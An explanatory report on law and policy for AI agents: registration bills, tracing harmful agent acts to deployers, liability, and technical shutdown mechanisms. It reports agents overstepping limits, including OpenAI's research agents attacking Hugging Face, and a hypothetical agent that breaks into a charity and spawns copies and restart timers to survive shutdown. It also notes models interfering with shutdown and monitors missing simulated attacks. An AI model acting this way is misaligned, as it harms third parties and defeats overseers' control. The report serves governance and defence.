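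The bill would have had little bearing on the July attack, because OpenAI's agents were not shopping or posting for users and used no interface built for agents. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) promoted the bill's register of "trusted AI agents" in the same week. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill also does not address agents that take over a user's web browser and use ordinary pages as though they were the user. A provider who wanted to avoid the register could build that kind of agent. The firm adds that the bill leaves open when an agent can bind its user to a contract and who bears the loss when an authenticated agent exceeds its instructions.

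Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, doubts that the FTC could verify that registered providers keep their promises. A log can show that an agent bought one printer rather than another, but there is not yet a reliable way to tell why, or whether the agent was serving the user or the seller. When several agents interact, investigators may be unable to trace a bad result to any one of them. Goodman thinks a law can push verification technology forward before it is ready if the institutions behind the law are strong enough. The FTC is weaker than it was, because the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the president may dismiss its commissioners. An agency that decides who may register can also favour some companies over others, and Goodman thinks the registration requirement in particular relies too much on the agency's independence.

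### An inventory inside each organisation

The Warner bill deals with agents arriving from outside. Many organisations also know little about the agents already inside their networks, which employees may have started on their own initiative or suppliers may have built into other software. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, believe that most organisations now use agents that nobody approved, often without their directors' knowledge.

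US Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September 2026. The bill would direct NIST to publish standards, guidelines and best practices within a year of enactment. According to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), these would cover how an organisation can find every agent on its systems, keep a continuous inventory of them, and verify who built and who operates each one without relying on the vendor's word. They would also cover live monitoring for problems such as prompt injection or data theft, and ways to withdraw an agent's access at any time. Sabin (2026), in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, adds that the inventory should be machine-readable and that the standards should include tamper-proof logs of agents'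 actions.

The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but Gottheimer's office states that federal agencies and contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. Sabin describes the effect on contractors more cautiously, as a push for those bidding for new work to meet the standards. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian government networks, would help apply the standards there. A company that sells to the government might find it easier to keep one inventory for its whole business than a separate one for its federal work, so the standards could spread further than the law requires. That depends on the cost, which nobody can estimate until NIST has written the standards.

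Such an inventory would have helped OpenAI in July, when it took nine days to find and shut down the last known copy of its research model. It would have helped Hugging Face much less, because the victim of an attack does not have the attacker's inventory. Neither Gottheimer's office nor Sabin mentions any duty to share one with a regulator or an injured outsider. Outsiders would benefit mainly later, if a court ordered the organisation to produce its inventory.

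The bill's supporters include the security company Palo Alto Networks and two companies whose business involves domain names, GoDaddy and Infoblox. Infoblox particularly praised the bill for favouring methods that build on the domain name system to find agents. The companies may well be right about the technology, but they also have a commercial interest in it, since they would expect to sell it. Sabin notes that other AI bills have made little progress in this Congress, and that American officials were urging other governments in the same week to keep regulation light.

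### Borrowing from company law

Several scholars propose giving deployers a reason to register, as company law gives founders. Founders register a company partly to gain limited liability, which means they usually lose only what they invested if the company fails. In return, the public gets the company's name and address, and a legal entity it can sue.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) argues for a new entity, the A-corp. Lawyers debate whether users or developers should pay for an agent's harms and whether victims should have to prove fault, but all of these positions depend on knowing which agent caused the harm. The longer article behind the idea, *How to Count AIs* (2026), proposes a public register that ties the actions of AI systems to known humans. It would extend the company registers that American states already run, and countries could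 recognise one another's entries as they do for ordinary companies. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, has shown interest. Its secretary of state and the head of an AI company have proposed a legal entity for agents (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026). The state would first test it under supervision, and only those who follow the rules would be protected from liability.

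In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) sets out three levels of registration with increasing obligations. Basic registration only assigns a unique identifier, which makes the agent visible to the legal system. Standard registration creates a "legal-governance object", an entry with defined attributes, and gives the registrant legal protections to encourage joining. Full registration requires a surety bond, which provides money if the agent causes a loss that its owner does not pay. It also requires a Ricardian contract, a document that both people and software can read, to govern disputes. Werbach would keep the register on a blockchain, a shared database that no single party controls.

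Werbach expects this to work without a government mandate. The register would give insurers information they now lack about agents, which could let them offer cover, and the prospect of cover would bring in more registrants. The bargain at the middle level is the weak point. Limited liability moves the part of a loss above the limit from the deployer to the victim. If registrants receive that protection without posting a bond, a victim could end up with a well-documented claim and nobody able to pay it. Werbach's answer is veil-piercing, the power of a court to ignore the limit and hold the owner liable. In ordinary company law, courts use it sparingly, mostly where owners have abused the company form.

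In November 2026, Blycha and colleagues proposed the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which would check agents' actions as well as register them. They argue that current login protocols can show that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person had the authority to grant the permission. AULA would register each AI system as a legal object, attached to one or more identified people or companies, and add machine-readable legal terms to the entry. When the agent tried to act, software would check the act against those terms and the law in force at that moment. If the responsible person withdrew the agent's authority, later checks would fail, which Blycha and colleagues call a legal kill switch.

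An independent registry, with a role for government, would hold the entries, and organisations would admit only registered agents. This would make registration a condition of doing business generally, whereas the Warner bill confines it to one means of access on the largest platforms. A shop could learn who is responsible for an agent before selling it anything. However, much of the economy would have to adopt the same system, and somebody would have to translate law into terms that software can apply, which is difficult for many legal duties. A program can check a spending limit, but "reasonable care" depends on circumstances that lawyers argue over for years. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge participants outside the framework as a limit, and leave empirical testing and a formal analysis of possible attacks for later work.

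### What drone registration has achieved

The United States already has a compulsory scheme for drones that links a register to a live identifier. Owners must register any drone that weighs more than 250 grams, and any lighter drone they fly for business. Recreational owners pay $5 for three years. Under a rule called Remote ID, which took effect for pilots in September 2023, most registered drones must also broadcast an identifying number, their position, and the position of either the pilot or the take-off point. Anyone nearby with a suitable receiver can receive the broadcast, but only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can match the number to a name, which it may share with the police. The scheme closely resembles the number plate that Zittrain proposed for agents.

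In December 2024, federal agencies put the number of lawfully registered drones at more than a million. That figure does not show what share of drones are registered, because the register leaves out unregistered ones. Receivers that listen for drone broadcasts cannot fully supply the missing count, since they detect only drones that broadcast.

Putting the identifier to use was harder. The FAA delayed enforcement for six months, until March 2024, partly because owners of older drones had trouble buying the add-on transmitters. That June the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that the police forces it interviewed knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in investigations. The FAA was building a system to give police the registration details but had no timetable for releasing it.

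The FAA has fined few drone pilots relative to the size of its register. In August 2024 it announced that it had proposed $341,413 in penalties against 27 people for drone violations of all kinds between October 2022 and June 2024, an average of about $12,600 each. Most of that period came before Remote ID enforcement began, so the total indicates how seldom the agency fined drone pilots in general, but it is only weak evidence about enforcement of the Remote ID rule. In 2024 Congress raised the maximum fine to $75,000 per violation.

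Drones should be easier to register than agents. A drone is a physical object in one place, its pilot is usually close by, and its manufacturer can build in a transmitter. An agent may have a deployer on another continent, and anyone can assemble one from free software. Experience with drones suggests that a register of agents could enrol many willing deployers if signing up were cheap. Catching deployers who didn't register would depend on whether police and regulators had the tools and training to use the register.

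### Small developers, bad actors and very short lives

Registration is hardest for people with the fewest resources. The Warner draft would give Ruth, with her home-made agent, the same duties as a company with millions of customers, including keeping real-time records and taking reasonable measures to ensure compliance. Certification would probably cost money, so the presumption of compliance would go mainly to companies that could afford to be certified. Self-attestation reduces the burden, as would a simple form and a low fee like the one for drones. Werbach's basic level has even lighter requirements.

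A law could also exempt harmless agents, as the drone rules exempt the lightest recreational models. But an agent's capacity for harm is harder to measure than a drone's weight, because the same software can book a restaurant table or empty a bank account, depending on the permissions its user gives it. An exemption based on those permissions would work better. For example, the law could require registration only for agents that can move more than a set sum of money.

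A public list of who runs which agent could also compromise privacy, exposing people to harassment or commercial profiling. AI Frontiers suggests that a third party keep the register and issue pseudonymous identifiers. In 2022 a federal appeals court rejected a drone retailer's argument that Remote ID, a similar arrangement for drones, was unconstitutional surveillance. That ruling offers limited guidance for agents, because a drone broadcasts from open airspace, while an agent's activity may include its user's medical searches and private messages.

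A more basic objection is that criminals will not register. The same is true of cars and drones, and the usual reply is that a register makes the unregistered easier to exclude and punish. This is only partly convincing for agents, because platforms cannot always recognise them. A prosecutor can win a conviction for failure to register without proving what the deployer intended, but investigators must first find the deployer. The penalty therefore helps most when they have a suspect but cannot prove a more serious offence. It does nothing about an agent whose deployer has died, and little about a copy of an open-weight model running in a country without a register.

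Registers can also fail in the opposite way, by listing dishonest people who appear respectable. A fraudster can attest to good conduct as easily as anyone else, and a place on an official list of trusted agents may make victims less careful. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (2026) describes a system intended to be quick enough to approve new services and curtail harmful ones. But the FTC would have 180 days for the first evaluation, so it might not discover a false attestation until long after victims had lost their money.

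Agents are hard to register because software can start thousands of copies in a minute and end them before an official could review a single registration. The 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board, which exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files according to Davis Wright Tremaine, all came from one company's tests. The register proposed in AI Frontiers would cover agents whether they last 20 milliseconds or 20 years, so software would have to issue the entries automatically.

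The alternative is to register the deployer or provider once and have that party number its own copies. The Warner draft takes the first step by listing providers. Drone law has a version of both steps, since a recreational owner holds one registration for all of his drones but must list the serial number of each one that broadcasts. For agents, this approach would keep the official list short and stable. However, the list would identify only the company, and an investigator would have to rely on whatever records the company had kept to find out which copy acted and on whose instructions.

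## Tracing an agent's act to a responsible person

A register can list the company behind an agent, but somebody still has to connect a harmful act to a particular person. That usually takes a chain of private records held by several organisations. Suppose a housing charity discovers that something logged in to its systems at 2:10 a.m. on 3 March and copied the details of 3,000 donors. The requests carried no agent identifier, and the charity does not know whether a person or an agent made them.

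### From the server log to a name

The charity starts with its own server log, which typically records the time of each request, the network address it came from and the credential used. The charity can read the log without anyone's permission, but may have already deleted it. Organisations choose how long to keep such logs, and small ones may delete them within weeks to save space. If the agent worked through an employee's web browser, its requests may look just like the employee's own.

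The credential leads to whoever received it from the charity, but that person may be the culprit or someone whose credential was stolen. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* points out that access tokens are specific to one service. A token in the charity's log therefore can't show what the same agent did elsewhere, or which other agents it started.

The network address is more useful for finding a stranger. Public directories list the organisation that controls each block of addresses, which in this case is a cloud company (the host). But addresses move between customers, and several customers can share one, so the charity must give the host the exact time of the requests and sometimes further technical details. The address can also point to the wrong party, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July partly from an application they had taken over, and the address led first to another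 company's customer. If the requests came through a relay service that keeps no logs, the charity may be unable to trace them any further.

If the address is genuine, the host can look up which customer was using it at 2:10 a.m., but the customer's file may contain little information. Cloud companies normally required an email address and a payment method from new customers but collected no uniform set of facts about them, according to respondents to a consultation summarised in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). That document is a later proposal from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that handles export controls.

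The Stored Communications Act, a federal law of 1986, governs what police can demand from an American hosting company. With a subpoena, which a judge doesn't have to approve in advance, they can get the customer's name, address, payment details and connection times. They need a court order based on specific facts to get more detailed records of activity, and generally a search warrant to get the contents of the customer's files.

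The charity can take a slower route by suing the unknown person as "John Doe" and asking the court for permission to subpoena the host for a name. It can't subpoena the host for the contents of the customer's files, so it would have to demand those from the customer after learning who that is.

Meanwhile the host may be deleting its logs, since no general American law sets a period for keeping them. The police can require a host to preserve its existing records for 90 days while they seek a court order, and can renew the demand for another 90. The charity, as a private victim, can't require this. It can ask the host to keep the records, but the host usually has no duty to do so until it receives a subpoena or court order.

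Payment records can identify a customer after the host's logs are gone. American banks must keep identifying information for five years after an account closes, so a card number can still lead to a name. A stolen card won't lead to the person who used it, and cryptocurrency payments can be hard to trace. Resellers, which rent computing from a large host and rent it out again, can also make tracing harder because the host's file may name only the reseller. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned that foreign resellers might not track who their customers are, in which case a subpoena would uncover little.

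Police who need records from a company in another country often have to ask that country's government for help, which can take months. To avoid this delay, the CLOUD Act of 2018 allows the United States to make agreements that let each country's police send orders directly to companies in the other. Jen Daskal, a national security lawyer, reports that the agreements with Britain and Australia are in place, but that talks with the European Union and Canada have stalled.

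### What the deployer and developer know

The account holder may not be the deployer, since an employee may have used the company's account or an intruder may have taken it over. To learn who gave the agent its task, the charity needs the agent's instructions and its history of actions, which the deployer may have kept. A court can order the deployer to produce them. American law requires people to preserve relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and judges can penalise those who don't. But in federal courts, the harshest penalties for losing electronic records apply only to someone who meant to deprive the other side of them. A deployer whose software routinely erased the history before anyone complained would probably face no penalty.

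If the agent used a model on the developer's machines, the developer may hold the model's text inputs and outputs, linked to a customer account. These are the best evidence of whether the deployer asked for the donor list or the agent took it on its own initiative, but the developer may not keep them for long. In 2025, OpenAI's standard practice was to delete such text after 30 days for businesses that connected their own software to its models, and it kept none for some customers under special agreements.

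A court can order a company to stop deleting records. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers, a federal judge ordered OpenAI to keep outputs it would otherwise have deleted, including those in chats users had asked it to erase. OpenAI's duty to keep saving new data ended that September. The order preserved the evidence, but it also covered the conversations of a very large number of people who had nothing to do with the dispute.

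These time limits matter because an investigator must often finish one step before starting the next. The charity might not learn which developer to approach until it has the deployer's name, and a John Doe subpoena can easily take more than 30 days. If the trace is slow, the investigator may identify a cardholder but find no record of what that person told the agent to do.

Open-weight models remove the developer from the chain, because the developer receives no data when a deployer runs a downloaded copy. A host that rents machines to the deployer does not normally inspect what its customers run. Only the deployer decides whether to log the model's inputs and outputs, and a deployer with something to hide can turn logging off. The site that supplied the weights may have a list of downloads, but many people download a popular model, and any of them can pass on a copy.

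Many people use an open-weight model through a company that runs it for them, and that company can keep the same records as a developer. This gap is complete only when deployers run the model themselves, which takes more skill and, for the largest models, a lot of hardware.

### Logs that show tampering

A log is weak evidence if its owner could have rewritten it. An agent that gains administrator access to the machine holding the log may also be able to rewrite it. Several proposals for agent identity and inventories therefore call for tamper-evident logs. In a common design, software computes a digital fingerprint of each entry and includes it in the next one. If someone later changes an entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in the next entry, and an auditor can find the mismatch.

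The owner could still rebuild the chain from the altered entry onwards. To guard against this, the software regularly sends the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as an auditor, who keeps it. The outsider learns nothing about the contents of the log but can later tell whether they have changed. However, this technique can't supply an entry that the software never made or correct one that was false from the start.

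The log must also still exist when somebody asks for it. Europe's AI Act requires providers and deployers of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. Many agents, including ordinary shopping assistants, fall outside that class. Extending this duty to all agents would give the charity a reasonable chance of completing its trace, but it would also require companies to store a great deal of private text about people who had done nothing wrong.

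If the software asks a person to approve risky actions, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* also suggests logging each approval. This would help a court distinguish a deployer who agreed to copying the donor list from one who never knew about it.

### Customer checks by cloud companies

The chain depends heavily on the host's customer records, and the US government has tried to make hosts collect better information. In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring American cloud companies to run customer identification programmes, much as banks do. Each host would collect a customer's name, address, phone number, email address, means and source of payment, and the IP addresses used to manage the account. If the customer was a company, the host would also have to identify anyone who owned at least a quarter of it or had substantial control over it. The proposal covered free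 trials and relay services as well as ordinary servers.

The proposal would have required hosts to verify these details only for foreign customers, because the order behind it dealt with foreign hackers. An American deployer could have given a false name without breaching the programme's verification rules. A foreigner could have tried to pass as an American, and the Bureau asked for comments on whether the required information would let hosts tell the two apart. Some respondents to the earlier consultation thought skilled criminals would evade any identity check.

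The proposal has not become law. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, listed it as unfinished in March 2025. *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, by VoveID, a company that sells identity checks, described it as still not final in May 2026. The proposal rested on two presidential orders. According to a March 2026 presidential notice on govinfo, President Trump revoked the 2023 order on AI in January 2025, while the 2021 order on foreign hackers remains among the measures under a continuing national emergency. The government therefore still has its basis for requiring American hosts to verify foreign customers, but it no longer has the order that directed it to extend those checks to foreign resellers, where tracing is especially likely to fail.

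Later measures have been narrower and deal mainly with China's access to advanced chips. A rule on chip exports to China, published in January, requires recipients under some licences to screen their customers to prevent unauthorised remote use (Federal Register, 2026). Another rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A deployer whose agent uses a hosted model can run the rest of the software on one cheap server, because the heavy computing takes place on the developer's machines.

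The *Cloud Security Act* (2026), a House bill introduced on 30 June, would allow and encourage hosts to report suspected misuse by customers associated with American adversaries. Current law generally prohibits companies from giving customers' records to the government on their own initiative, according to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), an announcement from Josh Gottheimer's office. The bill's co-sponsor, John Moolenaar, said that it would also require hosts to verify their users, but the announcement otherwise describes only voluntary reports. Such reports would do little to help the charity unless its intruder had foreign connections.

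None of these measures would give the charity a verified name for every cloud customer. A general rule could come closer, but it would still miss people who ran agents at home, stole an identity or rented computers in a country without the rule.

### Who pays once the deployer is known

Suppose the trace succeeds and leads to Martin, who runs a small fundraising business. He had told his agent to "find people who might support a homelessness appeal", but had not told it to break in anywhere. The charity needs a legal ground for making him, or the model's developer, pay for its losses.

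Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, describe how the law traces harm caused by objects back to a person. Makers can be liable for defective goods, and owners can be liable for some of the harm their animals do even if they were careful. Alexander and colleagues say this approach works best when people can control and predict the object, which is often not true of an AI agent.

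Agency law fits AI agents poorly because software cannot agree to act for anyone. The law often makes an employer pay for harm an employee causes at work, but only if the employee committed a legal wrong, which software cannot do. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, advise against applying this law directly. They instead use it to identify problems for engineers to prevent, such as agents exceeding their authority or serving someone other than the user.

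A business can still be responsible for what its software tells customers. Desai and Riedl mention the case of Air Canada, whose chatbot gave a passenger wrong advice about a discounted fare. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay, because it had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. The passenger had dealt with the airline and relied on its website. The charity, however, had no dealings with Martin, so it needs a rule that protects strangers.

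Negligence is such a rule. The charity would have to prove that Martin owed it a duty of care, that he failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a kind of loss the law compensates. It would have a good argument if he gave the agent hacking tools or ignored warnings about its behaviour, but a weak one if he used a reputable product with its normal safeguards. The charity could also sue the developer for inadequate testing. In many states it would face another obstacle, because courts restrict negligence claims by strangers who have lost only money.

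A defendant may also reply that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on negligence and personal injury, rejects that excuse when it comes from developers. It argues that AI systems are opaque and unpredictable partly because developers chose accuracy and efficiency over systems that people could understand. It concludes that courts should readily accept that developers owe a duty of care to people their agents injure, but should still decide on the facts of each case whether the developer was careless and whether the harm was too remote. This would get more victims into court without guaranteeing that they win. It would not directly help the charity, because the article concerns personal injury.

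Product liability depends more on the product than on anyone's conduct. The charity would argue that the developer sold a defective agent. American courts have not settled when software counts as a product, and in many states a victim who claims the design was defective must show that a reasonable alternative design existed. That is difficult and expensive to prove for a model that even its developer does not fully understand.

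European law will be clearer on whether software is a product. A new directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, says that it is. The directive also lets courts order a company to disclose evidence, and requires them to presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. That gives developers a reason to keep good records. However, only individuals can claim under the directive, so it would not help a charity. It also exempts free open-source software supplied outside a business.

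### Acts that nobody intended

Martin's case shows why some experts think American law has a gap. He did not intend the break-in, so prosecutors would struggle to convict him of hacking. The charity's negligence claims fail if he and the developer both took reasonable care, and its product liability claim fails if it cannot show a defect. If Martin had sent a human researcher who broke in on her own initiative, the charity could at least have sued her, and the state could have prosecuted her.

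*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report in which legal experts said it was unclear whether the company that built a model or the business that used it should bear the blame for an agent's act. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warned that an agent might do something a person could be prosecuted for and leave nobody legally liable.

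The gap is narrower than that remark may suggest, because in many incidents somebody was careless. In July, for example, OpenAI's staff had let a test continue after a security alert. But careful people also deploy agents, and a victim may not be able to prove carelessness if the logs are gone. The gap matters more because the Trump administration has chosen to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety was to make creators liable for what they build.

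Two proposals in Congress would place more liability on developers. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The Hawley-Murphy bill would still leave the charity without a remedy if the developer's limits had been reasonable. Trahan's approach would give the charity a remedy in that case, but it could also make developers pay for accidents they had no practical way to prevent.

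Making developers liable would also shorten the trace. The charity could sue the developer of the agent's model without first finding Martin, but it would need to prove which model the agent used. Proving that is fairly easy if the developer has logs of the attack. If the agent ran an open-weight model on a private machine, the charity might have to find Martin anyway to learn which model he had used.

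### The case for anonymity

Every improvement to the chain also makes it easier to identify people who have done nothing wrong. A tenant might use an agent to collect other tenants' complaints about a violent landlord, or an employee might use one to search public records for evidence of an employer's fraud. Both uses are lawful, but either person could be in danger if their name came out, and the threat of exposure alone may be enough to make them stop. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* concedes that reduced anonymity can threaten personal safety, hinder whistleblowing and discourage people from expressing new ideas.

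Ag有 logs are more sensitive than phone bills, which show whom a person called. A log may show what the person wanted, what the agent read during the task and which choices the person approved. Criminals could also use leaked logs to find wealthy users and learn which services their agents visit, then plant hostile instructions there.

South Korea's experience shows that the harms of compulsory identity checks can outweigh the benefits. From 2007 it required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. In 2011 hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of a popular web portal and its social network. The next year the Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the requirement, finding no meaningful fall in illegal posts and noting that users had moved to foreign sites. A compulsory identity scheme for agents could also expose law-abiding users' personal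 data while the people it was meant to catch went elsewhere.

Supporters of traceability reply that the trusted intermediary proposed in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* could hold the tenant's name while her agent presented only a code. If the landlord claimed that the agent had broken into his email, he would have to persuade a court to unseal the name.

American courts already make similar decisions when someone wants to unmask an anonymous writer. In 2005 Delaware's supreme court ruled that a local politician who wanted the name of an online critic had to try to notify the critic and produce enough evidence to take his claim to trial. It found that he had not met this test. The same test would stop a landlord who had only a suspicion, but it would also slow down honest victims, who may need the name to gather the evidence.

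Sealing the name protects the tenant only as long as the intermediary keeps hackers out and governments respect the limits on using the name. Daskal gives a reason to doubt that governments will. Britain used its CLOUD Act agreement to support a demand that Apple decrypt users' data, although the Act bars such agreements from creating new duties to decrypt. One safeguard would be to split the secret between two organisations, perhaps in different countries, so that neither could reveal a name alone.

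If the tenant's agent shows the same code everywhere, websites can combine their records and may work out who she is without asking a court. Using a different code for each site would prevent this, but a victim could not then tell that the agent in its logs had attacked ten other organisations. Only the intermediary could link the attacks, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* leaves open who should be allowed to ask it to do this, and under what conditions.

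## Technical ways to switch off an agent and their limits

A court or regulator can only order what somebody is technically able to do, and switching off an agent can mean several things. Suppose that Martin's fundraising agent, which copied the charity's donor list, is still running when the charity finds him. It runs on a server he rents from a cloud company, uses a developer's model over the internet, and can send mail through an email service. It has also set a timer that restarts it every night at 2 a.m. and started a second agent on another company's platform. If Martin ends the program on the server, the timer will restart it that night, the second agent will keep running, and the email service will send any messages it has already accepted.

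*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) examines how to prove that a long-running agent has stopped. In one example, a controller receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the agent's access token and sees that its process has ended. But another company's queue has already accepted a message from the agent, so a remote program can still complete a reservation. Zhu and Wang would treat the agent's authority as ended only when every service that could act on it has blocked the old permission and accounted for the work it accepted earlier. If any service provides no evidence, the result is "indeterminate", however long the controller waits. In their tests, blocking the old permission at the receiving service prevented an action that the agent had already scheduled, but cancelling the task or withdrawing its permission at the source did not. The method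 covers only services listed in advance.

Stopping an agent also does not undo its past actions. Martin would still have the donor list, and no switch can recall an email that somebody has read. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* therefore treats undoing those actions as a separate task that needs its own tools.

An order must also specify whether to stop one agent, all of one customer's agents, or a whole model. Stopping a whole model could cut off millions of people who have done nothing wrong. A developer often can't isolate one agent by unplugging a machine, because the same chips may process requests from many customers at once. It has to refuse that agent's requests instead. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account.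 The product then blocks the credentials that the agent needs.

### The deployer ends the process

Martin can stop the agent with the least damage to others, because ending his own program affects only his own work. This takes seconds if he is at his computer and the software has a stop button. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents. Twenty had a documented way to be paused or stopped. Four ran unattended with no documented way to do either, and some business platforms could only stop all agents at once.

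A stop button may also fail to stop everything an agent is doing. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six popular open-source frameworks, which are ready-made software for building agents. In all six, an action already under way could finish after the framework had reported the run cancelled. Five of the frameworks can ask a person to approve an action beforehand, but in all five, other actions in the same step could go ahead while the person was deciding. If Martin's agent proposed a refund and an email together, the email might go out while he was still considering the refund. Live models triggered this fault in 215 of 1,200 test runs. It did not appear on a benchmark of more natural tasks, because the models made their changes one at a time.

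A faulty cancellation usually lets through only the action under way, but that action could be a large payment. Khan's remedy is to make every action pass through a gate outside the framework. The gate blocked all the failures he had measured and added about a millisecond to each change, but it cannot stop actions that reach the outside world by another route. Controls outside the agent also matter because, in some tests, models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

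### The developer stops inference or cancels a key

The developer can stop Martin's agent without his help by refusing to run the model for it. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues studied relied on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so those three companies could have halted most of them. However, nine of the 30 let users choose between different companies' models, so those agents could continue with another model after losing one.

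The narrowest step is to cancel the API key that Martin's software uses to reach the model, but this can take longer than customers expect. Aikido, a security company, found that one type of Google key could still work up to 23 minutes after its owner had deleted it. At the pace of the July attack, an agent could take about 60 more actions in that time. A newer type of Google key stopped within about a minute and a third within about five seconds, so the longer delay seems avoidable. According to TechRadar's *You have no way to revoke it faster*, Google dismissed the problem as the normal delay while a deletion spreads through its systems, and Aikido advises customers to allow 30 minutes.

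Cancelling a key stops every program that uses it. If Martin's donation page shared the agent's key, the page's model-based features would fail too. Oracle's *Revoking an API Key* warns customers that they can't undo the cancellation and must set up each affected program with a new key. Martin could then create a new key for the agent, unless the developer suspends his whole account. A suspension stops all his agents that use the developer's models, including harmless ones, but he may be able to open another account under a different name.

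Withdrawing the model stops every agent that depends on the developer's copy of it. The weights survive, so the developer can start the model again. Deleting them would make the shutdown more lasting, but it would also destroy evidence and would not affect copies already downloaded or stolen. The developer must also find every saved version and every model derived from the original, which OpenAI failed to do in July.

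Someone has to notice a problem before an agent can be switched off. Axios reports on tests of the automated monitoring that Anthropic described in its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. The monitoring missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. People also take time to respond. In September, OpenAI told two members of Congress that it was building automated shutdown, but The Next Web reported that its staff still made the decision. Automation would remove that delay, but a false alarm could then halt legitimate work before anyone had checked the alarm. A House bill described by Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2026) would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep a way to slow, suspend or shut them down.

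### The host suspends the account or machine

The cloud company can stop Martin's server within seconds or minutes of deciding to, without his password or the developer's cooperation. This works equally well if the agent runs an open-weight model on the company's own machines. The decision may take much longer, since a busy server could be running either a harmful agent or a payroll system.

Suspending one server stops everything else on it, such as Martin's website. Suspending his account stops all his servers. If the account belongs to a reseller, suspending it could take hundreds of unrelated customers offline. Closing a data centre would affect everyone who uses it.

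A suspended server normally keeps its disk, including the agent's files, logs and any model weights. This helps investigators, but it also lets anyone who regains access restart the agent. Backups and copies with other hosts also survive. Martin could move his agent to a new host in minutes because its software is small and the model runs elsewhere. Someone running a large open-weight model would first have to find another host with enough suitable chips.

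Newer tools are meant to make it harder to restart an agent that has been shut down. Blycha and colleagues describe software from the chipmaker Nvidia that runs each agent in a sandbox and replaces its credentials whenever the sandbox restarts, so the old ones no longer work. Deleting the sandbox cuts the agent off from the program that supervises it, and the frozen agent cannot resume. Nvidia also has a hardware design that monitors agents from outside the computer they run on. The company says this can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its boundary. An agent that did harm through a permitted service would not necessarily trigger the quarantine.

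### Other services refuse the agent

The email service can close Martin's account, and the charity can cancel the login that the agent used. Each can act immediately on its own systems, without an order and without finding the deployer. If the service can recognise the agent's own credential, it can block the agent without blocking Martin, but if the agent and Martin share a login, both lose access.

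When a service refuses an agent, the agent is still running and able to try other services. Services may also fail to recognise an agent. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues studied, only seven published stable names and network addresses that websites could use to identify them, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests so that a site could verify where they came from.

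An agent is harder to refuse cleanly once it has passed authority to others. Suppose a food bank also uses the second agent that Martin's agent started. *VERA* (2026) points out that cancelling everything below Martin's agent would cut off the food bank too, whereas cancelling only the agents Martin deployed could miss one on another company's systems. It proposes cancelling a particular link in the chain of permissions. An agent then keeps working only if another valid chain supports it, so the second agent could continue for the food bank but should no longer act for Martin. Blycha and colleagues propose a scheme called AULA, which would cancel every credential derived from the withdrawn authority, including those of sub-agents. Both schemes depend on services checking for cancellations.

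Cancelling an agent's credentials may not shut it out permanently. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that a compromised agent may keep its registration and trusted connections after its access is revoked, and recommends removing the identity altogether. However, complete deletion could leave investigators without a record of what the agent did. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) separates suspended agents from retired ones and preserves the audit records of both. A legal order could likewise suspend an agent while a court hears the case and retire it afterwards.

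### A network operator blocks its traffic

An internet provider can block traffic to or from the server's address, sometimes within minutes. Martin's agent would soon stop making progress because it could no longer reach the model. An agent with model weights on its own machine could keep running, but it couldn't act on anything beyond the block. If the block ended or the agent found another connection, it could resume where it had stopped.

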